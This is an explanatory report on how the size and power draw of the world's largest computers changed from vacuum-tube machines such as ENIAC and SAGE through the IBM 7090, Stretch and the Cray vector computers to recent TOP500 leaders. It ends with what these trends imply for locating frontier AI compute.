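# The size and power of the largest computers, from vacuum tubes to microprocessors, and what the record suggests for frontier AI

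## How the size of a leading computer is measured

Since the 1940s, the basic technology of electronic computers has changed several times, from vacuum tubes to single transistors to microprocessors. Each change let engineers build an equally capable machine that needed less space and electricity, but the largest computers of each period still filled whole buildings. Governments bought most of them, for weapons research, climate modelling and other science. In the 2020s, private companies began to build even larger ones to train artificial intelligence (AI) systems. This record matters because another change of hardware may come, and nobody knows whether AI developers would use it to shrink their largest computers or to fit more computing power into the same building.

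People who cite this history often confuse how small a machine of fixed capability becomes over time with how large the biggest machine of the day is. *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, by Koomey, Berard and colleagues, compiled the speed and measured power of computers from 1946 to 2009 and found that computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years. At that pace, the power needed for a fixed task halves roughly every year and a half. Koomey and colleagues point out that designers can also hold power constant and let performance double. They had mobile devices in mind, where the battery limits power. A computer that fills a building doesn't have that limit, so its buyer can also let performance grow faster than efficiency and pay for the extra electricity.

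The two answers can differ greatly. In June 1993 the fastest computer on record was a CM-5 at Los Alamos, built by Thinking Machines with 1,024 microprocessors. The computer engineer Gordon Bell (2015), in *Supercomputers*, puts its speed at 60 billion calculations per second. By 2014 a crowd-funded company had delivered thousands of small computers called Parallella, which Bell says ran at 100 billion calculations per second on 5 watts and cost about $100 each. He gives no result for them on the CM-5's benchmark, so the comparison is rough. The fastest machine of 2013, China's Tianhe-2, by contrast drew 17,808 kilowatts.

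A hardware substrate is the physical technology that does the switching in a computer, whether vacuum tubes, discrete transistors, bipolar chips, CMOS microprocessors (CMOS is a kind of transistor circuit that draws power mainly when it switches), or some future successor. A leadership supercomputer is one of the few most powerful computers of its day, usually bought by a government for science or defence. Bell says such machines "extend the limits of size, technology, power, and buyer budgets". The definition is relative, so a machine can lose the title without changing. Japan's Earth Simulator, a machine for climate and earth science, ranked first in the world from 2002 to 2004. By November 2008 it ranked 74th on the TOP500 list, with the same processors and power draw.

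### Linpack and the TOP500

Speed is measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point. HPC Challenge, a set of supercomputer tests, counts only additions and multiplications on 64-bit numbers. This 64-bit arithmetic, or FP64, has a precision of about sixteen decimal digits and is the usual choice for scientific simulation. A gigaflop/s is 10^9 operations per second, and the prefixes tera (10^12), peta (10^15) and exa (10^18) are each a thousand times larger than the one before.

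Computers are ranked by their speed on a benchmark called Linpack, or HPL. According to TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark*, the computer solves a dense system of linear equations, one in which nearly every unknown appears in every equation, and the owner may choose the size of the system. Solving n equations takes about (2/3)n³ operations, and dividing that number by the running time gives the speed. The Earth Simulator solved 1,075,200 equations, which takes about 8.3 × 10^17 operations. At its listed speed of 35,860 gigaflop/s, the run must have lasted nearly six and a half hours.

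The TOP500 lists the 500 fastest computers by this test, and according to TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* its compilers have updated it twice a year since June 1993. For each machine it gives Rmax, the best Linpack result, and Rpeak, the theoretical maximum speed. For the Earth Simulator, Rmax was about 88 percent of Rpeak. TOP500 acknowledges that no other realistic application uses a machine as fully as Linpack does, but says it chose Linpack because results are easy to obtain for nearly every system. That is a fair defence for a historical series, where using the same test for thirty years matters more than using a realistic one.

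The list has gaps, though, because owners choose whether to submit their machines, so first place means only the fastest machine that anyone has submitted. Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues (2025) note in *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* that owners also measure and report the performance themselves, with almost no independent checks. TOP500 does pick a random sample of entries and ask the suppliers to put it in touch with the sites. That may catch errors in the list, but it cannot find machines kept off it for geopolitical reasons or because a company sees no benefit in publishing. Chinese institutions, for example, have been largely absent since 2023, after relations with the United States worsened, TechSpot (2026) reports. Then in June 2026 LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen that had not appeared on any earlier list, entered in first place at 2.198 exaflop/s. It was still first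 in November, when TOP500 (2026) announced an unchanged top ten.

The other gap is in precision. TOP500 requires full 64-bit arithmetic. It excludes methods that solve the equations at lower precision and then refine the answer, and methods that imitate floating-point arithmetic with whole numbers. Machines must also be able to solve a range of scientific problems. AI developers train their models mostly at lower precision, where machines can rank differently. On a companion test that permits mixed precision, TOP500 (2026) placed LineShine fourth, at 7.92 exaflop/s. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that experts thought LineShine's first place on the main list might reveal more about China's wish to display self-sufficiency than about its standing in AI.

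### Power, performance and efficiency

Floor area seems the natural measure of size, but it is a poor one. Bell gives 1,600 square feet (about 150 square metres) for ASCI Red, the American machine that led the list in the late 1990s. JAMSTEC's *Earth Simulator(ES1) System Overview*, from the Japanese agency that ran the machine, gives a building of about 50 by 65 metres. One of these is the floor under the computer and the other is the outline of a building, so nobody can compare them. Electrical power has troubles of its own, but it has a definition, and it obeys a simple identity:

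power = performance / energy efficiency

Energy efficiency here means FLOP/s per watt, so a machine's power equals its performance divided by its efficiency. This rearranges the measure behind the Green500, the companion ranking by efficiency, for which TOP500 divides a machine's best Linpack speed by its average power. If performance rises 100 times between two leading machines and efficiency rises 25 times, power rises 100/25 = 4 times. The power of the leading machine grows only when performance grows faster than efficiency, and it falls when performance grows more slowly. A better substrate raises efficiency but doesn't by itself determine whether power rises, because buyers decide how much performance to order within their budgets.

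The identity also holds between two machines on the same list. In June 2026 LineShine was about 22 percent faster than second-placed El Capitan, at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California. It drew 42 percent more power (42,220 kilowatts against 29,685) because it was also less efficient, delivering about 52 gigaflop/s per watt against El Capitan's 61.

It also gives a forecast of power from the growth rates of speed and efficiency. Bell finds that the speed of the top machine roughly doubled every year after 1993. Koomey and colleagues estimate that efficiency doubled every 1.57 years, or grew about 56 percent a year. If both rates held for the same machines, power would grow by a factor of about 2/1.56 each year, or nearly 29 percent, and by a factor of about 12 in a decade. This is an illustration more than a finding, because the efficiency estimate comes from a mixed sample of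 desktops, laptops, servers and larger machines, and its data end in 2009. But it shows how much power can climb even while efficiency improves quickly and steadily.

### Why published power figures disagree

Sources often give two or three power figures for a famous computer, usually because the figures describe different things. Nameplate capacity is the sum of the equipment's maximum ratings, which electricians use to size the cables. The machine seldom draws that much. System power is what the computer itself draws while it works, which for the TOP500 means while it runs Linpack. Facility power also includes the cooling plant and the losses in power conversion. Scogland, Azose and colleagues warn in *Node Variability in Large-Scale Power Measurements* that a reading for a whole facility usually includes storage and other computers on the site too, so it cannot be used as the figure for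 one machine.

Even the Linpack power figure can be partly an estimate. TOP500's *Energy Efficient High Performance Computing Power Measurement Methodology*, in a release candidate of version 2.0, sets three levels of measurement quality. At the highest level, the owner must meter every part of the system that takes part in the run. At the lowest, the owner meters some of the computing nodes, averages the readings over the core phase of the run (the part in which the calculation happens) and scales the result up to the full machine. A sample of 40 kilowatts is enough, which would be less than a thousandth of the total for a machine the size of LineShine. If the owner cannot meter the network, they may use an upper bound based on the maximum ratings of its parts, so a measured figure can include a little nameplate capacity. Fans and self-contained liquid cooling count as part of the computer.

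Engineers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory compared several ways of estimating a full system's power from a part of it and found that the estimates mostly agreed. Scogland and colleagues later found the same on older designs but not on newer ones. Colosse, a conventional machine, drew almost the same power throughout its seven-hour run. L-CSC, which used graphics chips, averaged 63.9 kilowatts over the first fifth of the core phase and 46.8 over the last fifth, because the work shrinks as fewer equations remain. The rules of that time let owners choose which part of the run to measure, and the owners of one machine had used this to report 10.9 percent less power. The newer rules require measuring the whole core phase. The same researchers found that 233 of the 267 power figures submitted for the Green500 of November 2014 were estimated from derived numbers rather than measured. Some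 entries have no power figure, including Microsoft's Eagle, seventh on the list of June 2026.

Errors of this kind run to perhaps 20 or 30 percent, but the published figures for the Earth Simulator differ by almost a factor of four. Bell's table and the machine's TOP500 entry both give 3,200 kilowatts, though these are probably one source, since Bell's table follows the TOP500 list. Wu-chun Feng, a computer scientist who helped to start the Green500, gave 12,000 kilowatts in an article about that ranking. No choice of sample or timing explains such a gap. The larger number may be facility power, or the capacity of the site's electrical supply, and the smaller one is the better guide to the computer itself. The choice affects the whole history of power use, because at 3,200 kilowatts the Earth Simulator drew less than the leader of 2009, Jaguar at the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee, while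 at 12,000 it would have drawn more than any leader in Bell's table before 2011.

Feng's article also gives a reason to be careful with it. The same figure that lists the Earth Simulator at 12,000 kilowatts lists a CM-5 at 5 kilowatts. With 1,024 processors, that is about 5 watts per processor, including memory and network, which seems too low given that ASCI Red needed about 88 watts per processor six years later. Dividing speed by power makes the problem clearer.

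| Machine | Linpack speed (gigaflop/s) | Power (kW) | Source of the power figure | Megaflop/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CM-5, 1993 | 60 | 5 | Feng | 12 |
| ASCI Red, 1999 | 2,400 | 850 | Bell | 2.8 |
| Earth Simulator, 2002 | 35,860 | 3,200 | Bell | 11.2 |
| Earth Simulator, 2002 | 35,860 | 12,000 | Feng | 3.0 |

If both of Feng's numbers were right, leading machines would have become four times less efficient in nine years, while computers in general were doubling their efficiency every year and a half. The 5 kilowatts may be the power of a single cabinet, or of a much smaller CM-5 than the one at Los Alamos. Either way, a growth curve that starts at 5 kilowatts would show power rising 2,400-fold between 1993 and 2002, and most of that rise would be an error. Bell's figures also need checking, though less urgently, because his table gives the Earth Simulator's speed as 35,860 in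 one row and 35,680 in the next.

### The rebound effect and why it matters for oversight

The rebound effect, a term from economics, is the share of an efficiency saving that greater use consumes. If a leading computer draws 100 units of power and efficiency improves 25 times, a successor with the same performance would draw 4 units, a saving of 96. If the buyer instead orders ten times the performance, the successor draws 40 units. Greater use has then consumed 36 of the 96 units, a rebound of 37.5 percent. With 25 times the performance, power returns to 100 units and the rebound is 100 percent. Above 100 percent, total power use rises. In the earlier example, where performance rose 100 times, power reaches 400 units and the rebound is over 400 percent.

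Personal computers came close to the middle case. Koomey and colleagues found that growth in performance per machine roughly cancelled the gains in efficiency, while the number of machines in use doubled about every three years on average between 1980 and 2008. These trends do not prove that efficiency caused the extra use. A government that wants a faster machine for its weapons laboratory may pay for one whether or not chips have improved, in which case the growth in power use has little to do with rebound in the strict sense.

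The size of the rebound matters for AI governance because large computers are easier to find. A computer that draws tens of megawatts needs a substation, a cooling plant and a large building, which an authority can find through utility records, planning permits or satellite images. Oversight that relies on this works only while the systems that matter stay large. If a new substrate made computing 100 times more efficient, a machine with LineShine's performance would need about 420 kilowatts, half of what ASCI Red drew, and would fit in an inconspicuous building. If the leading developers responded by ordering 100 times the performance, their sites would draw as much power as before and be as easy to find. But a smaller group could match the performance of today's largest machines with about 420 kilowatts.

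## 1945 to 1958: vacuum-tube machines that filled buildings

The first large electronic computers used vacuum tubes as switches, which made the machines big and hot. A tube is a sealed glass bulb with almost no air in it. A heater inside warms a metal electrode, the cathode, until electrons escape and fly to a second electrode, the plate, which has a high positive voltage. A wire grid sits between the two. A negative voltage on the grid repels the electrons and stops the current, so a small signal can turn a larger current on and off.

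The cathode has to stay hot even when the tube is idle, because a cold tube can't conduct. The heater of a common type, the 6SN7, drew 3.8 watts (0.6 amperes at 6.3 volts) however often the tube switched. The current through the tube itself and the losses in its power supply roughly doubled the total. A tube computer's power therefore depended mostly on how many tubes it had and very little on how much work it did. Its size also depended on the number of tubes, since each was several centimetres long and needed moving air around it.

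*Introduction to AN/FSQ-7* (1966), an Air Training Command manual for computer repairmen, shows what this meant in practice for the computer of SAGE, the American air-defence network of the late 1950s. After an operator pressed the power button, a generator took 60 seconds to raise the heater voltage from 20 to 100 percent, and the working voltages reached the circuits only once the tubes were hot. Each display console also had a switch position that kept its heaters on and drawing power while the console received no working voltages or signals and did nothing useful.

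### ENIAC

The University of Pennsylvania finished ENIAC in late 1945 for the US Army, which wanted it to calculate artillery tables. It had about 18,000 tubes, covered about 1,800 square feet (170 square metres) and weighed about 30 tons. Each second, it could do 5,000 additions or about 350 multiplications of ten-digit numbers.

At 3.8 watts each, the heaters of ENIAC's 18,000 tubes would draw 68 kilowatts. The best guide to the rest of the machine's power is EDVAC, which the same university built next. Ballistic Research Laboratories' *EDVAC* (1961), an entry in an Army survey of computers, lists 5,937 tubes and 52 kilowatts without air conditioning, or 8.8 watts per tube. At that rate, ENIAC would have drawn 158 kilowatts. Reported figures for ENIAC run from 150 to about 175 kilowatts. The Army's own breakdown of 1946 came to 150: 80 for heating the tubes, 45 for the direct-current supplies,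 20 for the fans and 5 for punched-card machines. Because the EDVAC figure excludes air conditioning, the comparable total for ENIAC is 130 kilowatts, without the fans. The estimate from EDVAC is about a fifth too high, which is close enough to show that tube counts can be used to estimate power.

EDVAC also shows how much a better design could save while still using vacuum tubes. It had a third of ENIAC's tubes and drew about a third of the power. It multiplied nearly as fast as ENIAC but added at less than a quarter of the speed. Much of the saving came from memory, because ENIAC held its twenty working numbers in tubes, while EDVAC stored 1,024 as sound pulses travelling through mercury.

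In a later interview, J. Presper Eckert, one of ENIAC's two chief designers, called fiction the popular story that switching on the machine dimmed the lights of Philadelphia. The city had about two million inhabitants. If each had one 60-watt bulb burning, the bulbs drew 120,000 kilowatts, and ENIAC would have added about an eighth of one percent. Cold tube heaters draw several times their normal current for a few seconds, but even ten times ENIAC's load would have been little more than 1 percent of that lighting, and a smaller share of the city's whole demand, which included factories and trams. Lights in the same building as ENIAC may have flickered.

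### From Whirlwind to SAGE

The largest tube computers grew out of a flight simulator. The historian Paul Edwards told their story in *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998), a public Computer Museum History Center lecture he shared with two engineers from the SAGE project. In 1944 the US Navy commissioned the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to build a simulator that could imitate any aircraft. Jay Forrester, who led the work, first tried mechanical computing devices but found them too slow. Around 1946 he heard about ENIAC and switched to digital electronics. A simulator has to respond to the pilot at once, so his computer, Whirlwind, had to be fast and reliable enough not to stop every time a tube burned out.

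These demands raised Whirlwind's cost to about $5 million, when other computer projects typically cost between $100,000 and $500,000. For 1949 MIT asked for $1.5 million, about 80 percent of what the Navy's research office had for mathematics. The Navy was considering a cut of about 90 percent when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. George Valley, an MIT professor working on air defence for the Air Force, then adopted Whirlwind to process radar data. Tube technology had not changed much in those months, but the Air Force had much more money to spend on the project. According to Edwards, the fear of Soviet bombers brought "almost unlimited funding", even though many senior Air Force officers did not want the system.

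The result was SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment). Radars sent their data by telephone line to a direction centre, where a computer tracked every aircraft in the region and helped officers guide fighters and missiles towards intruders. IBM built the computer, the AN/FSQ-7. Astrahan and Jacobs (1983), in *History of the Design of the SAGE Computer*, trace its design mostly to Whirlwind and to IBM's own work. The notes of one design meeting, *Group 62 Section Leaders Meeting*, record that the tube count had become "rather large" and that the prototype no longer fitted into its intended basement. The first direction centre, at McGuire Air Force Base in New Jersey, went into service in June 1958.

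### Two computers in every direction centre

A SAGE direction centre was a four-storey concrete building. *Sage*, by Everett, Zraket and Bennington, three of the system's designers, describes two identical computers on opposite sides of the second floor, with shared input and output equipment between them. One ran the air defence while the other stood by. Over a hundred officers and airmen worked in the building, most at consoles connected directly to the computer. MIT had recommended putting the centres underground, but Les Earnest, an engineer on the project, recalled that Pentagon officials thought this too expensive.

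The computer carried out about 75,000 instructions a second. An instruction could handle both coordinates of a position at once, which doubled the speed of such work, though Earnest said most of the computation was of other kinds.

The standby computer was there because tubes fail. EDVAC ran for about eight hours between errors. At the same failure rate per tube, a machine with 60,000 tubes would run for 48 minutes. Forrester had developed more durable tubes, and the SAGE crews also deliberately lowered the voltages on the standby machine to find weak tubes before they failed. Earnest guessed, without much confidence, that an AN/FSQ-7 ran for a couple of days between failures. With a second machine ready to take over, the total interruption was one to ten hours a year, according to Edwards.

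That reliability required keeping an extra computer running. According to Air Training Command, the standby machine kept its summaries of the air situation up to date, checked itself and other equipment, monitored the active machine and ran simulated attacks for training. This work was useful but did not increase the number of aircraft the centre could track.

Counts of the centres range from 22 to 27. The announcement of the 1998 lecture lists 22 command centres, while James Wong, a programmer who spoke there, remembered 25 sites, including those that supervised several direction centres. IBM gives 27 centres with two machines each, which accounts for 54 of the 56 machines built. The other two may be the development machines at MIT and at Kingston, New York, where IBM had a plant. If each of the 27 centres drew 3 megawatts, the usual figure, the network needed about 81 megawatts. That is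 nearly twice the power of LineShine, though no single site came close to LineShine's power.

Nobody seems to know exactly what SAGE cost. Edwards gives a range of $4 billion to $12 billion in roughly 1960 dollars. IBM reports a common estimate of $8 billion, and the Computer History Museum's *How Big Was SAGE?* says over $10 billion. The price of the computers is uncertain as well. IBM gives $30 million each, or about $1.7 billion for 56, but Edwards says IBM received about $500 million to build them, or about $9 million each. The higher price may include installation and maintenance. Even at that price, the computers would account for only about a fifth of an $8 billion programme, which also paid for buildings, communications and a very large programming effort.

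### How many tubes, and how much floor

Published sources differ on whether their tube counts cover one computer or two. Everett and colleagues give almost 60,000 tubes for a direction centre's AN/FSQ-7. MITRE's *Computer*, a short description from the research organisation that grew out of MIT's work on SAGE, gives 60,000 for each of the two machines, along with 13,000 transistors. The announcement of the 1998 lecture gives over 49,000 tubes per centre, and History of Information gives 49,000 for "computing system" in a drawing that shows both computers. A site could therefore have had as few as 49,000 tubes or as many as 120,000.

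The higher count is more likely. Wong recalled about 58,000 tubes in the development machine at MIT, which was a single computer without a standby. *IBM SAGE*, a web page by the computer enthusiast Thelen, also gives 58,000 for each computer. Everett and colleagues reported 60,000 tubes in about seventy frames, and the repairmen's manual numbers the units of equipment up to at least 67. Both computers used the same unit numbers, so a site had two of each unit that belonged to a computer and one of each unit that they shared. If the seventy frames match the numbered units, then 60,000 tubes is the count for one computer plus the shared equipment, and a whole site had somewhat fewer than 120,000. The figure of 49,000 might leave out the shared equipment or come from a different version of the machine.

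The floor areas are easier to reconcile. MITRE gives 7,500 square feet for each computer, so the pair took 15,000 (about 1,400 square metres). The whole second floor is usually given as about 22,000 square feet, which leaves room for the shared equipment and the maintenance consoles. IBM says the system occupied an acre, or 43,560 square feet, which is almost exactly two floors of the building and so probably includes the operators' rooms or the air-conditioning plant. Both organisations give the weight as 250 tons, and IBM's wording suggests this covers the pair.

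### What the three megawatts paid for

Almost every account of SAGE gives 3 megawatts for a site. A separate powerhouse stood beside each direction centre, and operators had to get its diesel generators running before starting a computer. Edwards explained that the centres had their own power plants mainly because the machines needed so much electricity, and partly because a war might cut the public supply. MITRE adds that each site needed new power lines.

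The sources disagree about how the 3 megawatts were divided. In *AN/FSQ-7*, a book about the machine, Ulmann (2014) assigns about 1 megawatt to the two computers together and all their associated equipment, which presumably includes the hundred or more display consoles, and the other 2 megawatts to lighting and air conditioning. But Peter Nurkse, who introduced the 1998 lecture, said that one computer alone took a megawatt. The table shows what each account implies for the rest of the site, with the computing equipment's power split equally between the two machines.

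| Part of a SAGE site | Power according to Ulmann (MW) | Power according to Nurkse (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| One computer, with its share of other equipment | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both computers | 1 | 2 |
| Lighting and air conditioning | 2 | 1 |
| Whole site | 3 | 3 |

Thelen, like Nurkse, says each computer used a megawatt, and he adds "another million watts to cool it". If he means a megawatt of cooling for each machine, the site would need 4 megawatts, which is more than anyone reports.

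A comparison with EDVAC gives some support to each account but doesn't settle which is right. If a site had close to 120,000 tubes, Ulmann's 1,000 kilowatts for computing comes to a little over 8 watts per tube, almost the same as EDVAC's 8.8. Nurkse's figure would mean about 17 watts per tube, and nothing about the AN/FSQ-7 suggests that its tubes needed twice as much power as EDVAC's. The cooling figures favor Nurkse's account. EDVAC's air conditioner drew 25 kilowatts, about half as much as the 52-kilowatt computer. At that ratio, 2 megawatts of computers would need about 1 megawatt of cooling, which fits Nurkse's account very well. Ulmann's account needs twice as much power for lighting and cooling as for computing.

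The plant also had to cool and light a building full of people, which explains some of that excess. The 3 megawatts may also be the capacity of the supply rather than a measured load. Ulmann's figure comes from a book-length study that separates the loads, while Nurkse's comes from a remark in a welcome speech. Half a megawatt per computer is therefore the better estimate, though a full megawatt remains possible.

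The choice of power figure matters when comparing an AN/FSQ-7 with a single scientific computer, which usually has no standby machine or hundred consoles, and whose published power normally excludes the building's cooling. An AN/FSQ-7 was about fifteen times as fast as ENIAC, if its instructions are compared with ENIAC's additions. At half a megawatt, it drew a little over three times the power, so efficiency had improved about four and a half times in thirteen years. The full 3 megawatts is twenty times ENIAC's power, but it includes a second computer and the cooling of a four-storey building, so using it would wrongly suggest that tube computers had become less efficient.

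## 1958 to 1993: transistor machines and the Cray vector computers

Unlike a tube, a transistor switches current inside a solid piece of semiconductor, so it has no cathode to keep hot. It also works at much lower voltages and takes up a small fraction of the space. Computer makers changed from tubes to transistors around 1960, and in a few cases designed a transistor machine to do the same job as a particular tube machine. These cases are the best evidence of how much electricity new hardware saves when the work stays the same.

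### The IBM 709 and 7090

The IBM 709 was a scientific vacuum-tube computer. The 7090, which IBM began delivering in December 1959, was a transistor version that could run the same programs. In *7090 Data Processing System* (1959), a bulletin for people who knew the 709, IBM promised at least five times the speed, up to 70 percent less power and air conditioning, and up to 50 percent less floor space. By IBM's timings, an addition took 4.8 microseconds instead of 24, and a division 33.6 instead of 240, so addition was five times as fast and division about seven times.

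The Livermore laboratory owned both machines, so we can check IBM's claim about power. Ballistic Research Laboratories (1961) lists Livermore's 709 at 192 kilowatts and 134 kilovolt-amperes. Somebody must have swapped the two numbers, because kilovolt-amperes, which measure the load on the wiring, can't be lower than kilowatts. The entry also gives the ratio of kilowatts to kilovolt-amperes as 0.70, which matches 134/192. The 709 therefore drew 134 kilowatts. Livermore's 7090 is listed at 28 kilowatts, or 79 percent less.

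The true saving may have been a little smaller. The air conditioner for Livermore's 709 had a capacity of 30 tons, enough to remove about 105 kilowatts of heat. If the 709 normally drew no more than that, the saving was 73 percent, close to IBM's figure. Space Technology Laboratories, an aerospace contractor that also owned both types, reported 160 kilovolt-amperes for a 709 and 35 for its 7090, a saving of 78 percent.

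Figures from different sites are much less useful. Twelve owners of a 709 reported between 70 and 212 kilowatts, with a median of about 108. The range is probably this wide because some owners counted more tape drives and printers than others. For the 7090, IBM and two customers gave about 5.8 kilowatts, which can hardly include the whole system. Union Carbide gave 300 kilovolt-amperes, which may be the capacity of its electrical supply.

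The saving in space was smaller than the saving in power. Livermore's 7090 covered 200 square feet (19 square metres), compared with 250 for its 709, and each machine had a room of 25 by 40 feet. Livermore put the 7090 in a room that had held an older tube computer, and only had to drill new cable holes and move some cable trays. A typical 7090 cost $2.9 million, about 10 percent more than an average 709.

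The 7090 was five times as fast as the 709 and used 70 to 79 percent less power, so it was 17 to 24 times as efficient. At the average rate that Koomey and colleagues found, that improvement would take six or seven years.

### A transistor computer for SAGE

The Air Force planned the same change for its air-defence network. IBM designed a transistor computer, the AN/FSQ-32, to succeed the AN/FSQ-7. Planners estimated in 1958 that the new machine would have seven times the computing capacity of the old one. Air Defense Command wanted thirteen of them, ten for new command centres in underground bunkers.

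Ballistic Research Laboratories (1961) has two power figures for the SAGE computer. IBM gave 750 kilowatts for the pair of computers at a SAGE site, or 375 each. System Development Corporation, which wrote SAGE's programs, gave 1,500 kilowatts for its installation in Santa Monica, or 750 each if that figure also covers a pair. The estimate of half a megawatt per computer lies between these two per-computer figures. IBM also counted only 50,000 tubes for the pair, or 25,000 each, which supports the lower published counts and is hard to reconcile with MITRE's 60,000 per computer.

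One AN/FSQ-32 needed 107 kilowatts in its first version and 203 with extra memory and tape drives. It could add two numbers in 2.5 microseconds, 4.8 times as fast as the AN/FSQ-7, which took 12. It needed between a seventh and just over half as much power, so it could do 9 to 34 times as many additions for the same energy. The range is wide because the AN/FSQ-7's power is very uncertain, but it includes the whole range for the 7090. These figures leave out cooling. The Army's entry lists another 345 kilowatts of air conditioning for the larger version, though some of that may be heat to be removed rather than electricity used.

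Floor space is again hard to compare. The AN/FSQ-32's equipment took up 887 to 1,161 square feet (82 to 108 square metres). IBM's figure of 22,500 square feet for the AN/FSQ-7 covers a whole floor, including maintenance and programming rooms. SDC put the AN/FSQ-7's equipment alone at 1,508 square feet, so the transistor version may have saved only a quarter to two fifths of the area.

The computer's performance had little to do with its cancellation. A presidential committee concluded that engineers might be able to protect the bunkers, but that the blast and electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear attack could still destroy their communications. The Defense Department stopped production in December 1959, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved the end of the bunker programme by March 1960. The Air Force finished one bunker, for the Ottawa sector, in 1963 and equipped it with a vacuum-tube AN/FSQ-7.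 The transistor machine's prototype went to SDC, where the Pentagon's research agency used it to study how one computer could serve many people at once.

The Air Force therefore had a tested design that could have cut the power consumption of SAGE's computers by at least half, but it kept running the tube machines. Mike Loewen, a technician, worked on one of them, an AN/FSQ-7, until the Air Force shut it down in August 1983, according to his account to SMECC, an Arizona museum that collects memories of these systems.

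The Air Force did buy transistor computers for BUIC (Back-Up Interceptor Control), which was meant to take over if parts of SAGE failed. Like SAGE, it received radar data, tracked aircraft and sent instructions to weapons. According to a fact sheet from Burroughs, the manufacturer, the central equipment, called the AN/GSA-51, had two computer modules, six memory modules and three input/output modules. Either computer could use any memory module. BUIC kept one spare module of each kind, so only one memory module in six was a spare, whereas SAGE kept a complete second system on standby. If a module failed, BUIC could find the fault and rearrange itself in 15 to 30 seconds.

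The Burroughs fact sheet doesn't give BUIC's power or floor area, so the savings in either can't be calculated from it. But BUIC was clearly smaller. Robert Nelson, who led a five-man installation team, recalled installing one BUIC in June 1965 and another in August. Another technician, who worked with a related Burroughs system at the Pentagon, remembered each memory module as a cabinet about six feet high and three feet wide. Equipment like this would fit in a large room. BUIC was only a backup, though, so part of the difference in size may be because it had less work to do.

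### Stretch, the 6600 and the Cray-1

Livermore's 7090 drew about 100 kilowatts less than its 709, but the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in New Mexico used transistors mainly to get a much faster machine. According to Bell, IBM set out in 1956 to build a computer more than 100 times as fast as existing ones, at a price of $10 million. Los Alamos received the result, Stretch, in 1961. The Computer History Museum's *Model 7030 (“Stretch”) operator console* gives its speed as 714,000 additions a second and its cost as $8 million. A complete Stretch took up about 2,000 square feet (190 square metres), according to the museum's *IBM Stretch Engineering Console*, and drew about 100 kilowatts. Stretch missed its speed target and IBM stopped selling it within a year, but it was the fastest computer in the world until 1964.

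| Machine | Technology | Additions per second | Power (kW) | Additions per second per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AN/FSQ-7, one computer | tubes | 83,000 | 375 to 750 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| IBM 709, Livermore | tubes | 42,000 | 134 | 0.3 |
| AN/FSQ-32 | transistors | 400,000 | 107 to 203 | 2.0 to 3.7 |
| IBM 7090, Livermore | transistors | 208,000 | 28 | 7.4 |
| Stretch | transistors | 714,000 | 100 | 7.1 |

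Additions are a narrow measure, and these machines worked with numbers of different lengths, so small differences in the last column mean little. The gap between tubes and transistors is much larger. Stretch and the 7090 had almost the same efficiency, but compared with the 709, the 7090 drew about a fifth as much power and Stretch about three quarters as much. A transistor machine with the 709's speed and Stretch's efficiency would have needed about 6 kilowatts. By the measure of rebound used for a leading computer and its successor, Stretch's higher performance offset about 73 percent of the possible power saving.

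Control Data delivered the next leading machine, the CDC 6600, to Livermore in 1964. Its designer, Seymour Cray, had moved his laboratory to his home town in Wisconsin, away from the distractions of a growing company. IBM's president complained in a memo that a team of 34 people, "including the janitor", had overtaken his much larger company. The 6600 had ten units for arithmetic and logic that could work at the same time. Its successor, the 7600 of 1969, was more than five times as fast. It had a faster clock and used pipelining, starting one operation before the previous one had finished, as on an assembly line.

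Cray left Control Data in 1972, when the company could not pay for two large projects at once, and founded Cray Research. The first Cray-1 went to Los Alamos in 1976. It was a vector computer, in which a single instruction could add or multiply two lists of up to 64 numbers. Its peak speed was 160 megaflop/s, and it cost $5 million to $8 million. Bell's timeline also lists a speed of 26 megaflop/s, probably a benchmark result, so ordinary programs ran well below the peak.

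Bell rates the final stage of the Cray-1's power supplies at 114 kilowatts. The machine may have drawn somewhat less than its supplies were rated for, and the figure excludes the refrigeration plant. By this figure, the Cray-1 needed 14 percent more power than Stretch. Fifteen years of hardware improvements had gone almost entirely into performance rather than lower power use. The Cray-1's peak speed was about 224 times Stretch's rate of additions, though comparing a peak with additions favors the Cray-1.

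Cray Research then added processors to the same basic design. Bell gives the speeds of these later machines but not their power. The first power figure in his table of the fastest computers is 850 kilowatts, for ASCI Red in 1999. The last column below therefore shows only the power each machine would have needed if every processor had drawn as much as a complete Cray-1.

| Machine | Year | Processors | Peak speed (gigaflop/s) | Power at 114 kW per processor (kW) |
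|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cray-1 | 1976 | 1 | 0.16 | 114 |
| X-MP | 1982 | 4 | 0.8 | 456 |
| Y-MP | 1988 | 8 | 4 | 912 |
| C90 | 1991 | 16 | 16 | 1,824 |
| T90 | 1995 | 32 | 64 | 3,648 |

The real figures were probably well below these, because later chips held more circuits and used less energy per operation. Faster clocks increased power use, however, so the column is a rough guide, not a strict upper limit. Even at the estimated figure, a C90 would have drawn less power than a SAGE site. The T90 could have drawn more, but it came after the vector machines had lost first place.

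Growth rates give a second reason to expect modest power use. From the Cray-1 to the T90, peak speed rose 400 times in 19 years, or about 37 percent a year. Efficiency had to grow only that fast to keep power use constant. At the 56 percent a year that Koomey and colleagues found for computers in general, the power use of Cray's machines would have fallen by about 12 percent a year. Their circuits probably improved more slowly than the average computer's, but efficiency could have grown considerably more slowly than 56 percent a year without power use rising.

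### Short wires and hot circuits

Cray's customers could have paid for more electricity, but engineering problems kept the machines small. A Cray-1 running all year at 114 kilowatts used about a million kilowatt-hours. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a high price for the 1970s, that would have cost $50,000, or at most 1 percent of the price of the machine. Cooling might have doubled the bill.

The clock was one reason to keep wires short. A computer's clock divides time into short cycles, and a signal usually has to get from one part of the machine to another within a cycle. Signals in a wire travel about 20 centimetres in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second). The Cray-1 had an 80-megahertz clock, so a cycle lasted 12.5 nanoseconds and a signal could travel 2.5 metres at most. The signal also had to pass through several switches in that time, which left much less time for the wire. With the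 T90's 450-megahertz clock, the limit was about 44 centimetres.

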